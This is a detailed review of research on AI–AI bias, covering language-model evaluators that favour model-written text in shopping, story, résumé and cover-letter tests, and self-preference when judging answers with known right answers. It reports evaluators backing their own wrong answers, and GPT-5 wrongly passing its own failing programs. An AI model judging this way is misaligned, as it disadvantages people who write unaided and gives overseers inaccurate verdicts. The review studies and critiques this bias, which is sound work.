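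Most of these doubts don't undermine the product result. The gap is too large to be sampling error, and inconsistency can't explain why people and models leaned in opposite directions. It is still unclear how much of the gap comes from the models' preference for the text and how much from people's dislike of it. The results for papers and films are compatible with bias, but also with models responding to the same qualities as people, only more consistently.

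### The exchange with Yu

Yu (2025) responded to the study two months later in a letter to PNAS, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*. Yu pointed out that none of the descriptions carried an author's name, so the models may have responded to surface regularities in the prose, which Yu calls "style-based overfitting", rather than to the authors as a group. Yu also suspected that the AI texts were more polished, especially if amateurs had written the human ones, and suggested adding texts by experts. Yu added that models trained to imitate effective communication might favour such text for efficiency rather than out of prejudice.

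In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) accept a description of the result in terms of style. They say that a model that favours a product because its description is written in the typical AI style is still treating style as evidence of something it doesn't show, and that people who write unaided are still disadvantaged. The original article calls the cost of avoiding this disadvantage a "gate tax", the price of access to a good model. Yu's distinction still matters for finding the cause. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that models may be reacting partly to signs of social background in human prose, such as dialect.

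Kulveit and colleagues respond to the concern about polish by saying that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers take great care over abstracts. This is only partly reassuring because the original article describes the product texts as "classified ads" from the users of an e-commerce site. Their main answer is that they measure AI–AI bias as the amount by which the models' preference for AI text exceeds people's, so the human rate should already include the effect of any polish that people appreciate. They acknowledge that this relies on treating the human assistants' opinions as the truth.

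On efficiency, they reply that calling text "effective" means little without saying for whom. Model-written text may well be more effective at persuading AI evaluators, but that is the risk they set out to study. This reply works well for the products, where the text that persuaded the machines put people off. It doesn't settle Yu's point about polish for papers and films, where people also liked GPT-4's text.

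### A shared liking or self-preference

The same five models wrote and judged the descriptions, so the data can also show whether each model favours its own writing. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the results from the researchers' public records, which contain 21,828 valid choices but cover only 93 of the 100 papers. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this as a competing interest.

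Each dataset gives a grid of five writers by five evaluators, and the diagonal contains the cases where a model judged its own text. A high rate there doesn't prove self-preference. GPT-4 might choose its own listings often because every model likes them, or because GPT-4 likes model-written listings whoever produced them. Żatuchin separates these effects with an equation:

AI-choice rate = overall average + appeal of the writer's text + the evaluator's general lean + own-model premium + noise

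The premium applies only to the five diagonal cells. In a complete grid, it equals their average minus the average of the other twenty.

For products, the average was 78.8% when the evaluator was the writer's "own" and 77.5% otherwise, a premium of 1.3 points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. The pooled estimate was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). To check how easily chance could produce this, Żatuchin reassigned which evaluator counted as each writer's own in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a premium at least as large.

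A premium of five points is unlikely, because the pooled data would have revealed one that large 97% of the time. A premium of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. The film data alone are less conclusive, because they had only a 42% chance of revealing a five-point premium. By comparison, the five models chose GPT-4's product listings 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

The order of the two texts might have hidden a premium, because position had very large effects. Llama chose by position in 72% of the pairs that contained its own product listing, compared with 26% of those that contained another model's. This lowered the rate at which it chose its own listings from 83% to 63%. In the pairs where it gave the same answer in both orders, it favoured its own text over other models' text by only about two points. Żatuchin could make this check for only four of the 15 rows in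 the three grids (a row is one writer's text in one dataset), and on average the result did not change.

When different models share a preference for AI-style text, the same text does well and people who write unaided do worse whichever model an employer uses, and combining several models does not remove the preference. Self-preference would have different consequences. If each model favoured its own prose, applicants would do best to guess which one the employer used, and the employer could reduce the effect by using several.

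A shared preference is also weaker evidence of bias, since evaluators may agree on a text because it is better. The five models chose GPT-4's product listings between 77% and 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%. Machine authorship alone can't explain that difference. Either GPT-4 wrote better listings or its prose had more of whatever the evaluators respond to.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found a similar pattern in summaries. Its machine evaluators preferred model-written summaries to human ones, including summaries by models smaller than themselves. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording. The paper suggests that models with different training may still have some stylistic features in common.

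### Stories and literature reviews

Newer models have produced text for two similar comparisons. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 stories that people had posted to a Reddit writing forum and had five models write 20 stories each. The writers included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A group of 115 people and one machine evaluator, the older Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them. These are the average scores for five of the qualities:

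| Quality | People: human stories | People: model stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People rated the two sets of stories about equally. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the models' stories. Llama's scores significantly favoured the models' stories on all eleven qualities. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama hadn't written any of the stories, so any bias here would be AI–AI bias.

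People and Llama differed less than the significance tests suggest. On overall creativity, Llama's gap of 0.10 points was no larger than the people's gap of 0.11. Only Llama's gap was statistically significant, because its scores varied much less and people supplied only about two ratings per story. Still, Llama's gap was larger on nine of the eleven qualities, even though it rated the human stories so highly that the other stories had little room to score better.

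Two features of the design complicate the comparison. The human and model stories were written from different prompts, so one set may have had better material. Raters could also read the stories in Italian, the native language of 105 of the 115, and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones. Raters who read the human stories in Italian were therefore reading a model's prose, which could have hidden a difference in style that readers of the originals would have noticed.

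Experts and machine disagreed more sharply in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares literature reviews drafted by people and by AI agents. The experts ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen evaluator gave those drafts an overall Elo rating of 310 and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so these ratings imply that a human draft would almost never win. The same evaluator agreed moderately well with the experts on how thoroughly each draft covered the literature, with a rank correlation of 0.55. It agreed with them less on questions such as whether the sources supported the claims. The human benchmark is more convincing here than in the shopping test, because experts are well placed to notice what a polished but shallow review leaves out.

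### Studies that found no such preference

A study of search engines provides a counterexample, though its models are now old. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) used 4,000 pairs of a search query and a web passage, split equally among four levels of relevance assigned by human assessors. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the relevance of both versions. The rewritten passages received slightly more low grades than the originals, whereas a preference for model-written text should have raised their grades.

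In a second test, the researchers put search results in the ideal order according to the human assessors and had Gemini evaluate the ranking with the original passages and then with the rewritten ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ranking scored 0.883 with the originals and 0.868 with the rewrites in one set of queries, and 0.818 and 0.825 in the other. Neither difference was significant. Balog and colleagues did find a strong bias toward rankings produced by language models, which Gemini rated above rankings based on the human assessors' own judgments.

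The format of the question may explain part of the disagreement with Laurito and colleagues. Their forced choice magnified any slight preference, whereas Gemini graded one passage at a time on a four-point scale, where a slight preference would rarely move a passage up a grade. But format can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also scored its stories one at a time, on a five-point scale, and still favoured the models. Nor did a forced choice always produce a preference for AI text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, asked models to choose between unlabelled human and AI texts, and they picked the AI text about 50% of the time.

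The experiments also differ in that Gemini Flash rewrote an existing passage, probably keeping much of its content and structure, while the models in the product experiment wrote from a list of features. *Blind to the Human Touch* found that, for summaries, the preference grows as the two texts become less alike. If the same is true here, light rewriting should produce a weaker preference.

The evaluator's task probably matters too. Whether a passage answers a query is a fairly definite question that the evaluator can settle by reading the passage. But there is no right answer about which of two identical products to recommend, so the evaluator has almost nothing but style to go on. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) supports this. Five models scored summaries by people and by models, and the researchers excluded each model's scores for its own work. Despite their liking for polish, all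 five rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and on faithfulness to the original text, as human readers did. The human advantage was smaller on coherence and conciseness, and several models' summaries matched or slightly exceeded the human ones.

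## Résumé experiments that hold the candidate fixed

The shopping and film experiments used people's choices to estimate how much better the model-written text was. For hiring, Xu and colleagues instead had models choose between two descriptions of the same job candidate, so the candidate's merit couldn't explain the choice, and then adjusted statistically for writing quality. The raw preference they found is more lopsided than any in the shopping test, but how much of it is bias depends almost entirely on whether the adjustment works.

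### One candidate, two summaries

The experiment used 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. Job seekers in 24 occupations had written them before language models came into wide use. Nine models, all released in 2024 or earlier, read each résumé with its opening summary removed and wrote a replacement of 30 to 80 words. Each model then judged its own summary against the human one without seeing the rest of the résumé.

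This design holds the candidate fixed, but not the information the evaluator sees. Part of the preference could be a sensible response to extra facts in the model's summary, like the university degree in the earlier example. A recruiter with the full résumé would find the degree further down the page, so its absence from the other summary would matter less.

A model can also add claims that the original résumé doesn't support. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, had three downloadable models rewrite real résumés in ten successive steps to match job postings. A check of every rewritten sentence against the original flagged 37% to 74% as unsupported. Replacing or removing this content undid nearly all of the apparent gain in match. These models were tailoring résumés to a posting, and the screening tool was a similarity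 score, so the rates may not apply to the short summaries that Xu and colleagues used. But they show that a rewritten résumé can easily describe a better candidate than the original does.

### Statistical parity and equal opportunity

Xu and colleagues took two measures of bias from research on fair algorithms. One of them, statistical parity, requires an evaluator to select from two groups at the same rate, in this case its own summaries and the human ones. The parity gap is the share of pairs in which the evaluator picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the human one.

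Equal opportunity requires an evaluator to select equally good members of two groups at the same rate. Xu and colleagues measure how often the evaluator picks the better of two summaries. The equal-opportunity gap is this rate when the evaluator wrote the better summary minus the rate when a human did. "Better" refers to presentation quality, since both summaries describe the same candidate.

Suppose the model's summary is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the human summary is better in the other 40. A perfect judge picks the better summary every time, so its parity gap is 20 points (60 minus 40) and its equal-opportunity gap is zero (100% minus 100%). A second judge picks the model's summary in all 60 pairs where it is better and in 20 of the 40 where the human summary is better. Its parity gap is 60 points (80 minus 20) and its equal-opportunity gap is 50 points (100% minus 50%).

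A parity gap alone is therefore weak evidence of bias. Even a perfect judge would produce a 98-point gap if the model's summary were better in 99 of 100 pairs.

### Results before and after the adjustment

To find the equal-opportunity gap, Xu and colleagues needed to know which summary in each pair was better. They didn't know this for most pairs, so they used a regression, a statistical model that estimated how the evaluator's choice was affected by who wrote the summary and by a set of measurements of its text. They then used the regression to predict how often the evaluator would pick its own summary if both texts had the same measurements.

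They ran a second version of the experiment, in which each model only polished the human summary and was told not to add or remove anything. The table gives the gaps for both versions in percentage points.

| Evaluator | New summary: parity gap | New summary: adjusted gap | Polished summary: parity gap | Polished summary: adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 48.7 |
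| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 90.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 88.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 91.2 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 50.2 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −11.0 | −5.9 |

A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own text about 91% of the time and the human text 9% of the time. GPT-4o's raw gap of 97.6 points means it chose its own summary in 98.8% of pairs. The adjusted gaps for the six larger models, 67 to 82 points, correspond to rates of 83% to 91%.

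The adjusted range has also changed between versions of the paper. Xu and colleagues reported 68% to 92% in the abstract they published at a 2025 conference.

### What the text measurements can and can't adjust for

The regression includes the number of words, the share of long words, the use of pronouns and other parts of speech, and scores for qualities such as analytical style, confidence and emotional tone. Two more scores measure how closely the summary resembles the rest of the résumé, in meaning and in wording respectively. Xu and colleagues treat all of these as stand-ins for presentation quality.

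This list leaves out much of what makes a summary good, such as whether it picks out the experience an employer would care about most and whether it is specific where the other summary is vague. If the measurements capture only half of the real difference in quality, the other half stays in the estimate and looks like bias, which would make the adjusted gap too large.

The adjustment can also remove the effect that the experiment is meant to study. Long words, few pronouns and a confident tone are part of what makes text sound like a language model. Suppose an evaluator favours summaries with long words for no good reason, and models use more long words than people do. The regression would attribute the preference to word length, so the adjusted gap would show little bias even though people who write more plainly would still lose.

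These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the data don't show which is larger. GPT-4o's results are also harder to interpret because it chose the human summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs. Authorship alone therefore predicts nearly 99% of its choices, which leaves very little for the text measurements to explain. Those measurements probably lower the estimate mainly because they vary with authorship. For example, a summary that a model wrote from the rest of the résumé will tend to resemble it. When two factors vary together this closely, a regression can't easily separate their effects, and its result depends heavily on a few exceptions.

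The adjusted gap also differs slightly from the gap in the definition of equal opportunity, because it describes pairs in which both texts have the same measurements. An evaluator with a slight but very consistent preference for its own text would pick that text in nearly all of those pairs, giving an adjusted gap near 100 points. If it still picked the human summary whenever that was clearly better, its equal-opportunity gap would be small.

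### Eighteen human annotators

Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 annotators through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, to judge which of two summaries was better. Each annotator judged 30 pairs without being told who had written the summaries. Nine compared human summaries with those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3, with three annotators per model. The other nine compared the models' summaries with each other.

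All three models consistently chose their own summaries over the human ones, even when the annotators disagreed. This is more direct evidence than the regression because it doesn't depend on word counts. But it comes from only 30 pairs per model, and this bias can be detected only in the pairs where people preferred the human summary. Xu and colleagues describe the result in words and don't give a rate.

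With only 30 pairs, the comparisons between models can establish little. When Llama chose between its own summaries and GPT-4o's, the estimated bias was 12.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −21.9 to 47.3. In another version of the paper, Xu and colleagues report almost the same estimate with an interval of 12.4 to 13.4 and call it significant, but that interval is far too narrow for so few pairs.

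The annotators and the models also had different tasks. The annotators could open the full résumé and had to choose the summary that represented it more effectively. The models saw only the summaries and had to say which candidate's résumé was stronger. The annotators could therefore prefer an honest but modest summary that the models rejected, without either group making a mistake.

### When the model only polishes

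The polishing experiment addresses one of the main doubts about the design, that models might prefer their own versions because those contain extra information. The prompt instructed models to keep every claim the same, preserve names and numbers, and stay close to the original length, so the two summaries in a pair should contain nearly the same information. The six larger models still preferred their polished versions, with adjusted gaps of 47 to 69 points. Extra information therefore can't be the whole explanation.

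GPT-4o's adjusted gap fell from 82 points to 49, and Qwen's from 78 to 47. Extra information may explain much of the drop, but a light edit also keeps more of the human style, which would weaken a preference for AI-style text too.

Better writing may still explain the preference. The prompt asked the models for a clearer and more polished text, and if they always succeeded, a perfect judge would always choose the polished version. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the applicant's summary opens with the fragment "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic with over 20 years of customer service expertise". GPT-4o rewrote it to describe "a dedicated, driven, and dynamic professional", which is smoother but hardly more informative. Not every model followed the instructions. Llama 3.2 1B added experience in "driving business growth", which the original summary never mentioned.

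In part of their test, Chen and Xiao also found that polishing the text with AI was among the presentation changes that made verdicts least stable, even though the facts stayed the same.

### A preference for one's own text or for any model's text

Xu and colleagues also had models choose between their own summaries and another model's, which is the comparison that can reveal self-preference. The pattern is much weaker there.

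DeepSeek chose its own summaries over GPT-4o's 64% of the time, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own 70% of the time. GPT-4o therefore preferred DeepSeek's summaries slightly more often than DeepSeek did, which is the opposite of what we would expect from self-preference. Against Llama's summaries, DeepSeek chose its own 84% of the time and GPT-4o chose its own 73% of the time. After the adjustment, these rates fell to 58% and 52%. Llama had almost no preference between its own summaries and those of the other two.

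The adjusted gaps between models range from −18 to 16 points, whereas the gaps were 72 to 82 points when the same three models compared their own text with human text. Most of the models' preference for their own text over human text is therefore probably a response to model-written text in general, whether because of its style or its quality. This fits Żatuchin's finding that the models in the shopping, paper and film experiments showed little or no extra preference for their own text. The most direct test would have GPT-4o choose between a human summary and one by DeepSeek, but the experiment didn't include such pairs.

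When the models only polished the human summaries, GPT-4o's versions lost every comparison with the other two models. DeepSeek and Llama each preferred their own versions to GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o preferred both of theirs to its own by about 49 points. Perhaps GPT-4o made lighter or worse edits. Either would explain why the evaluators agreed and why GPT-4o's preference for its own text over human text fell so much in this version of the experiment.

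### The shortlisting simulation

To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist. In each run, they drew five candidates from one occupation and pooled two summaries of each, the original and one written by the evaluator. The evaluator then picked four of the ten summaries. They repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations and averaged the results for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3.

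Without bias, two of the four places should go to human-written summaries on average. Model-written summaries took more than half of the places in every occupation. The imbalance was greatest in sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and the car trade.

The abstract reports that candidates who used the evaluator's model were "23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted", which understates their advantage in the simulation. The figure behind this claim shows the AI percentage minus the human percentage, so 23 and 60 are gaps in percentage points. If the percentages are shares of the shortlist, a gap of 60 points would mean that model-written summaries took 80% of the four places and human summaries took 20%, or 3.2 places against 0.8. Since the pool contains five of each, a model-written summary would be four times as likely to get a place, or 300% more likely. A gap of 23 points would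 mean about 2.5 places against 1.5, which makes a model-written summary about 60% more likely to get one. If the percentages are each group's rate of success, the imbalance is larger still, and 60 points would mean 3.5 places against 0.5.

Pagan and colleagues repeat a similar confusion in a later study of cover letters. They report that models in the résumé experiment favoured their own résumés "67–82% of the time", but those figures are gaps, which correspond to rates of 83% to 91%.

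Unlike the pairs, the simulation can show when wording mattered more to the evaluator than the difference between candidates. An evaluator that cared only about the candidates would fill the four places with both summaries of the best two people. If it gives three places to model-written summaries, it has chosen at least three people and left out the human-written summary of at least one of them in favor of someone else's summary. However, the evaluator again saw only the summaries, and it could have learned much more about how the candidates differed from their work histories.

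Real applicants also don't compete against model-written versions of their own résumés. The advantage in a real pool would depend on how many applicants used a model, and would disappear if they all used the same one equally well.

### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the bias. One adds an instruction to the evaluator's prompt, telling it not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the résumés and to focus only on the quality of the content. The other is a majority vote between the evaluator and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had little or no preference for their own text. These are the adjusted gaps in percentage points:

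| Evaluator | No remedy | Added instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well for Llama but much less well for the other two. GPT-4o still picked its own summary about 80% of the time. The majority vote brought that down to 65%.

Both remedies target self-recognition, a model's ability to tell that it wrote a text. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But their own comparisons between models give this explanation little support, since GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. The instruction may work for another reason, such as directing more of the evaluator's attention to content.

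The paper reports how the remedies changed the bias, but not whether the evaluators still made good choices. This omission matters a great deal for the majority vote. Suppose the two small models choose at random. Half the time they agree and decide the result, and otherwise the evaluator decides. Half of all decisions are then random, so the panel has half the evaluator's bias but also half its advantage over chance. If the evaluator alone picked the better candidate 80% of the time, the panel would do so only 65% of the time.

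The smallest model may well be choosing almost at random. It chose its own summary 48% of the time, and the text measurements explained almost none of its choices. The vote reduced the adjusted gaps by 60% to 71%, somewhat more than expected from random votes alone. But an evaluator that chose at random would be unbiased and still useless for hiring. Testing each remedy on pairs of different candidates, one of them known to be better, would show whether it removes the bias while preserving the evaluator's ability to pick the better candidate. An employer or regulator would need that evidence before deciding whether to require either remedy.

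### Cover letters by eleven models

If all applicants use language models, a preference for AI-style text gives no one an advantage, but a preference for a particular model's text still could. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested this with newer models. They took ten real job descriptions and chose 50 candidates for each from the public résumé collection that Xu and colleagues used. Half of the candidates matched the job closely and half matched it moderately, according to a measure of text similarity.

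Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, ran on their developers' servers and also served as evaluators. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, were small enough to run on a laptop. The evaluators scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the résumé alone, the letter alone, and both together. The study included no human-written letters, so it can't measure bias against people who write unaided.

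When evaluators saw only the letters, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average for the same candidates, and those written by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 points below. When evaluators also saw the résumé, the largest average advantage for any writing model fell to 0.12 points. The candidate mattered far more than the writing model, since close matches scored 2.12 points higher than moderate matches when evaluators had both documents.

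Pagan and colleagues also report self-preference. With both documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But most of the other evaluators also favored these models' letters. Measured against the average preference of the other eight evaluators, the self-preference is only about 0.13, 0.08 and 0.02 points, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference.

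Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues had each evaluator rank 50 candidates on their résumés. They then paired the top 25 with letters from one model and the bottom 25 with letters from another, and counted how many of the top 25 lost their place. About two did even when everyone used the same model. In the worst pairing, with Llama 3.1 8B writing for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, about 1.8 more lost their place. The largest increase for a single evaluator was 3.2 of 25.

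The evaluators also varied a lot in how biased they were, and their order changed when they were given résumés as well as cover letters. Pagan and colleagues ranked them by how far each one's average ranking of the eleven writers was from a tie. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased evaluator when given only letters and the least biased when also given résumés. Adding the résumé made DeepSeek V3.2 more biased. An employer who tested evaluators on cover letters alone could easily choose the wrong one for judging letters and résumés together.

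The paper's full title describes the preference as "independent of candidate quality". The design supports this, since every model wrote for the same candidates, but the preference isn't independent of the quality of the letters. Evaluators most rewarded similarity to the job advertisement, which had nearly three times the effect of readability, the next feature. A letter similar to the advertisement may be better because it addresses the job closely, or it may just repeat the advertisement.

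GPT-4o-mini's letters suggest that some of the advantage came from repeating the job advertisement. They followed the advertisement more closely than any other model's letters did, and resembled it more than they resembled the candidate's résumé. They scored 0.44 points above average when evaluators couldn't see the résumé and 0.05 below when evaluators could. The evaluators may have treated similarity to the advertisement as a sign of a suitable candidate, then relied on it less once they had better evidence. But a preference for the style could also fade if evaluators paid less attention to the letter when they had a second document to read.

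Pagan and colleagues found that twenty measurable features of the text explained the scores almost as well as knowing which model had written each letter. They take this as evidence that the bias works through "stylistic cues", such as length, word length, tone and similarity to other documents. Xu and colleagues used very similar measurements as signs of quality in their regression, and counted only what these did not explain as bias. The first study would therefore treat a preference for longer words as part of the bias, while the second would reduce its estimate of bias to account for it. Neither regression can show which treatment is right, because that depends on whether the feature helps an evaluator find better candidates.

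## Experiments scored against known right answers

A maths problem has a right answer, and a computer program either passes its tests or fails them. If an evaluator compares its own answer to such a question with another model's, and only one is correct, researchers know which it should have picked without adjusting for length or asking a panel of readers. They can then count how often the evaluator picked its own answer when that answer was wrong.

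Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on tasks with known right answers. Each model answered maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). It then compared its answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders, and could declare a tie.

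Models that did better on a test also preferred their own answers more often, and the answers they preferred were usually correct. In maths pairs with exactly one correct answer, when Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. On the other two tests, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81% and 89%.

But when Qwen2.5 72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Weaker models generally did this less. The 97% and the 86% are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. If it always picks its own answer when it is right and 86% of the time when it is wrong, about 97% of its picks will be correct if it is wrong in only 4% of the pairs. The 97% figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the evaluator's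 verdicts, and the 86% figure for detecting bias.

### Legitimate and illegitimate self-preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, turn this distinction into a formula. The legitimate self-preference rate is how often an evaluator backs its own answer when that answer is better. The illegitimate rate is how often it backs its own answer when that answer is worse. (They average the probabilities that the model gives to each vote, instead of counting votes.) "Accuracy" here means how often the evaluator's own answer is the better one in the pair. The evaluator's votes for itself are therefore:

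share of votes for itself = accuracy × legitimate rate + (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate

A perfect evaluator would vote for itself exactly as often as its answer was better, so the bias is this share minus accuracy:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × illegitimate rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first term "unearned credit" and the second "unrecognized merit". Suppose the evaluator's own answer is better in 70% of pairs, and that it picks its own answer in 90% of those pairs and in 40% of the pairs where its answer is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and its unrecognized merit is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The bias is the difference, 0.05, because the evaluator picks its own answer 75% of the time when it should do so 70%.

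The two terms can cancel. If the same evaluator backed only 83% of its better answers, the bias would be almost zero, even though the evaluator would still back 40% of its worse ones. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on the illegitimate rate.

### Replacing one wrong answer with another

An illegitimate rate of 40% could still have little to do with who wrote the answer. The evaluator gave a wrong answer because it couldn't solve the problem, and an evaluator that can't solve a problem will often fail to recognise the solution.

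Roytburg and colleagues control for this by replacing the evaluator's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the correct answer it is compared against. If the evaluator picks its own wrong answers 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only 5 of the 40 percentage points are due to self-preference. In the formula, the unearned credit of 0.12 then splits into 0.105 that the other model's answers would also have received and 0.015 that only the evaluator's own answers receive.

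They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. These are some of the results:

| Test | Evaluator | Backs its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Maths (MATH500) | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
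| Maths (MATH500) | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Programming (MBPP+) | Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| News summaries (XSum) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The last column is the difference between how often a model chose its own inferior answers and how often it chose other models' inferior answers, not a corrected rate. Qwen2.5 7B chose its own 37.6% of the time and other models' about 32.7% of the time, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. GPT-4 chose other models' inferior news summaries about 70% of the time, far more often than its own.

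The AlpacaEval and news rows have no answer key. For AlpacaEval, an answer counts as worse if at least two of three other models preferred the competing answer, a method from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 decided which news summaries were better. The control is less exact for these rows because two pieces of advice that both lose to a third may not be equally bad, whereas two maths answers can be equally wrong.

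Some of the maths results come from very few questions. For example, the 20-point excess for Qwen2.5 72B comes from only 20 questions, because the model made few mistakes. Its illegitimate rate is also well below the 86% that Chen and Wei's team found for the same model on the same test. Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes may explain part of the difference.

### The meaning of the 89.6% figure

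Roytburg and colleagues describe their main figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they say that 51% of earlier findings remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the measured bias remained after the control. In the introduction, they say that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of it, which would mean that the control removed most of the bias.

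The results support the paper's introduction. The table gives the percentage by which the control reduced each illegitimate rate, such as 87% for the fall from 37.6 to 4.9. These reductions average 89.6% without the four news-summary rows and 93.5% with them. According to the paper's conclusion, only 10.4% of the bias exceeds the control.

This average makes self-preference look somewhat rarer than it is. A negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100%, so Llama 3.2 3B's result on the multiple-choice questions enters the average as 167% and offsets other models' remaining bias. If every negative excess counted as zero, the average reduction would be about 85%. The average also hides large differences between models. For Qwen2.5 72B, 31% to 40% of the original rate remained on the three tests with answer keys.

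### Favouring an author or repeating a mistake

The remaining excess may come from repeated mistakes rather than favour to the author. Suppose a model wrongly answers C to a multiple-choice question, and another model wrongly answers B. When the first model later compares the two answers, it may make the same mistake and pick C, whoever wrote it. The control would count this as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by keeping only replacement answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the evaluator's own answer. Averaged over the three tests with answer keys, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own answers by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5 72B by 7.9. The other eight models showed no excess. A few large models therefore seem to respond to something in their own answers besides the conclusion, such as the reasoning or the wording.

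The same problem affects a result for newer models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write programs for 177 tasks. Each model then judged whether a single program would pass a single test. The researchers could run the tests, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly judge that a failing program would pass when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. The ratio was about 6 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model also made by OpenAI, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

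GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 evaluators, with 97% of its verdicts correct, even though its ratio was 20. Because it rarely passed other models' failing programs, even a modest error rate on its own programs would produce a high ratio. For example, 2% against 0.1% gives the same ratio as 20% against 1%.

Strong programmers may also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for anyone to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 evaluators had judged them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the hardest group, 15 in the next, 7 in the third and zero in the easiest. gpt-oss-120b's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty seems to explain its errors there.

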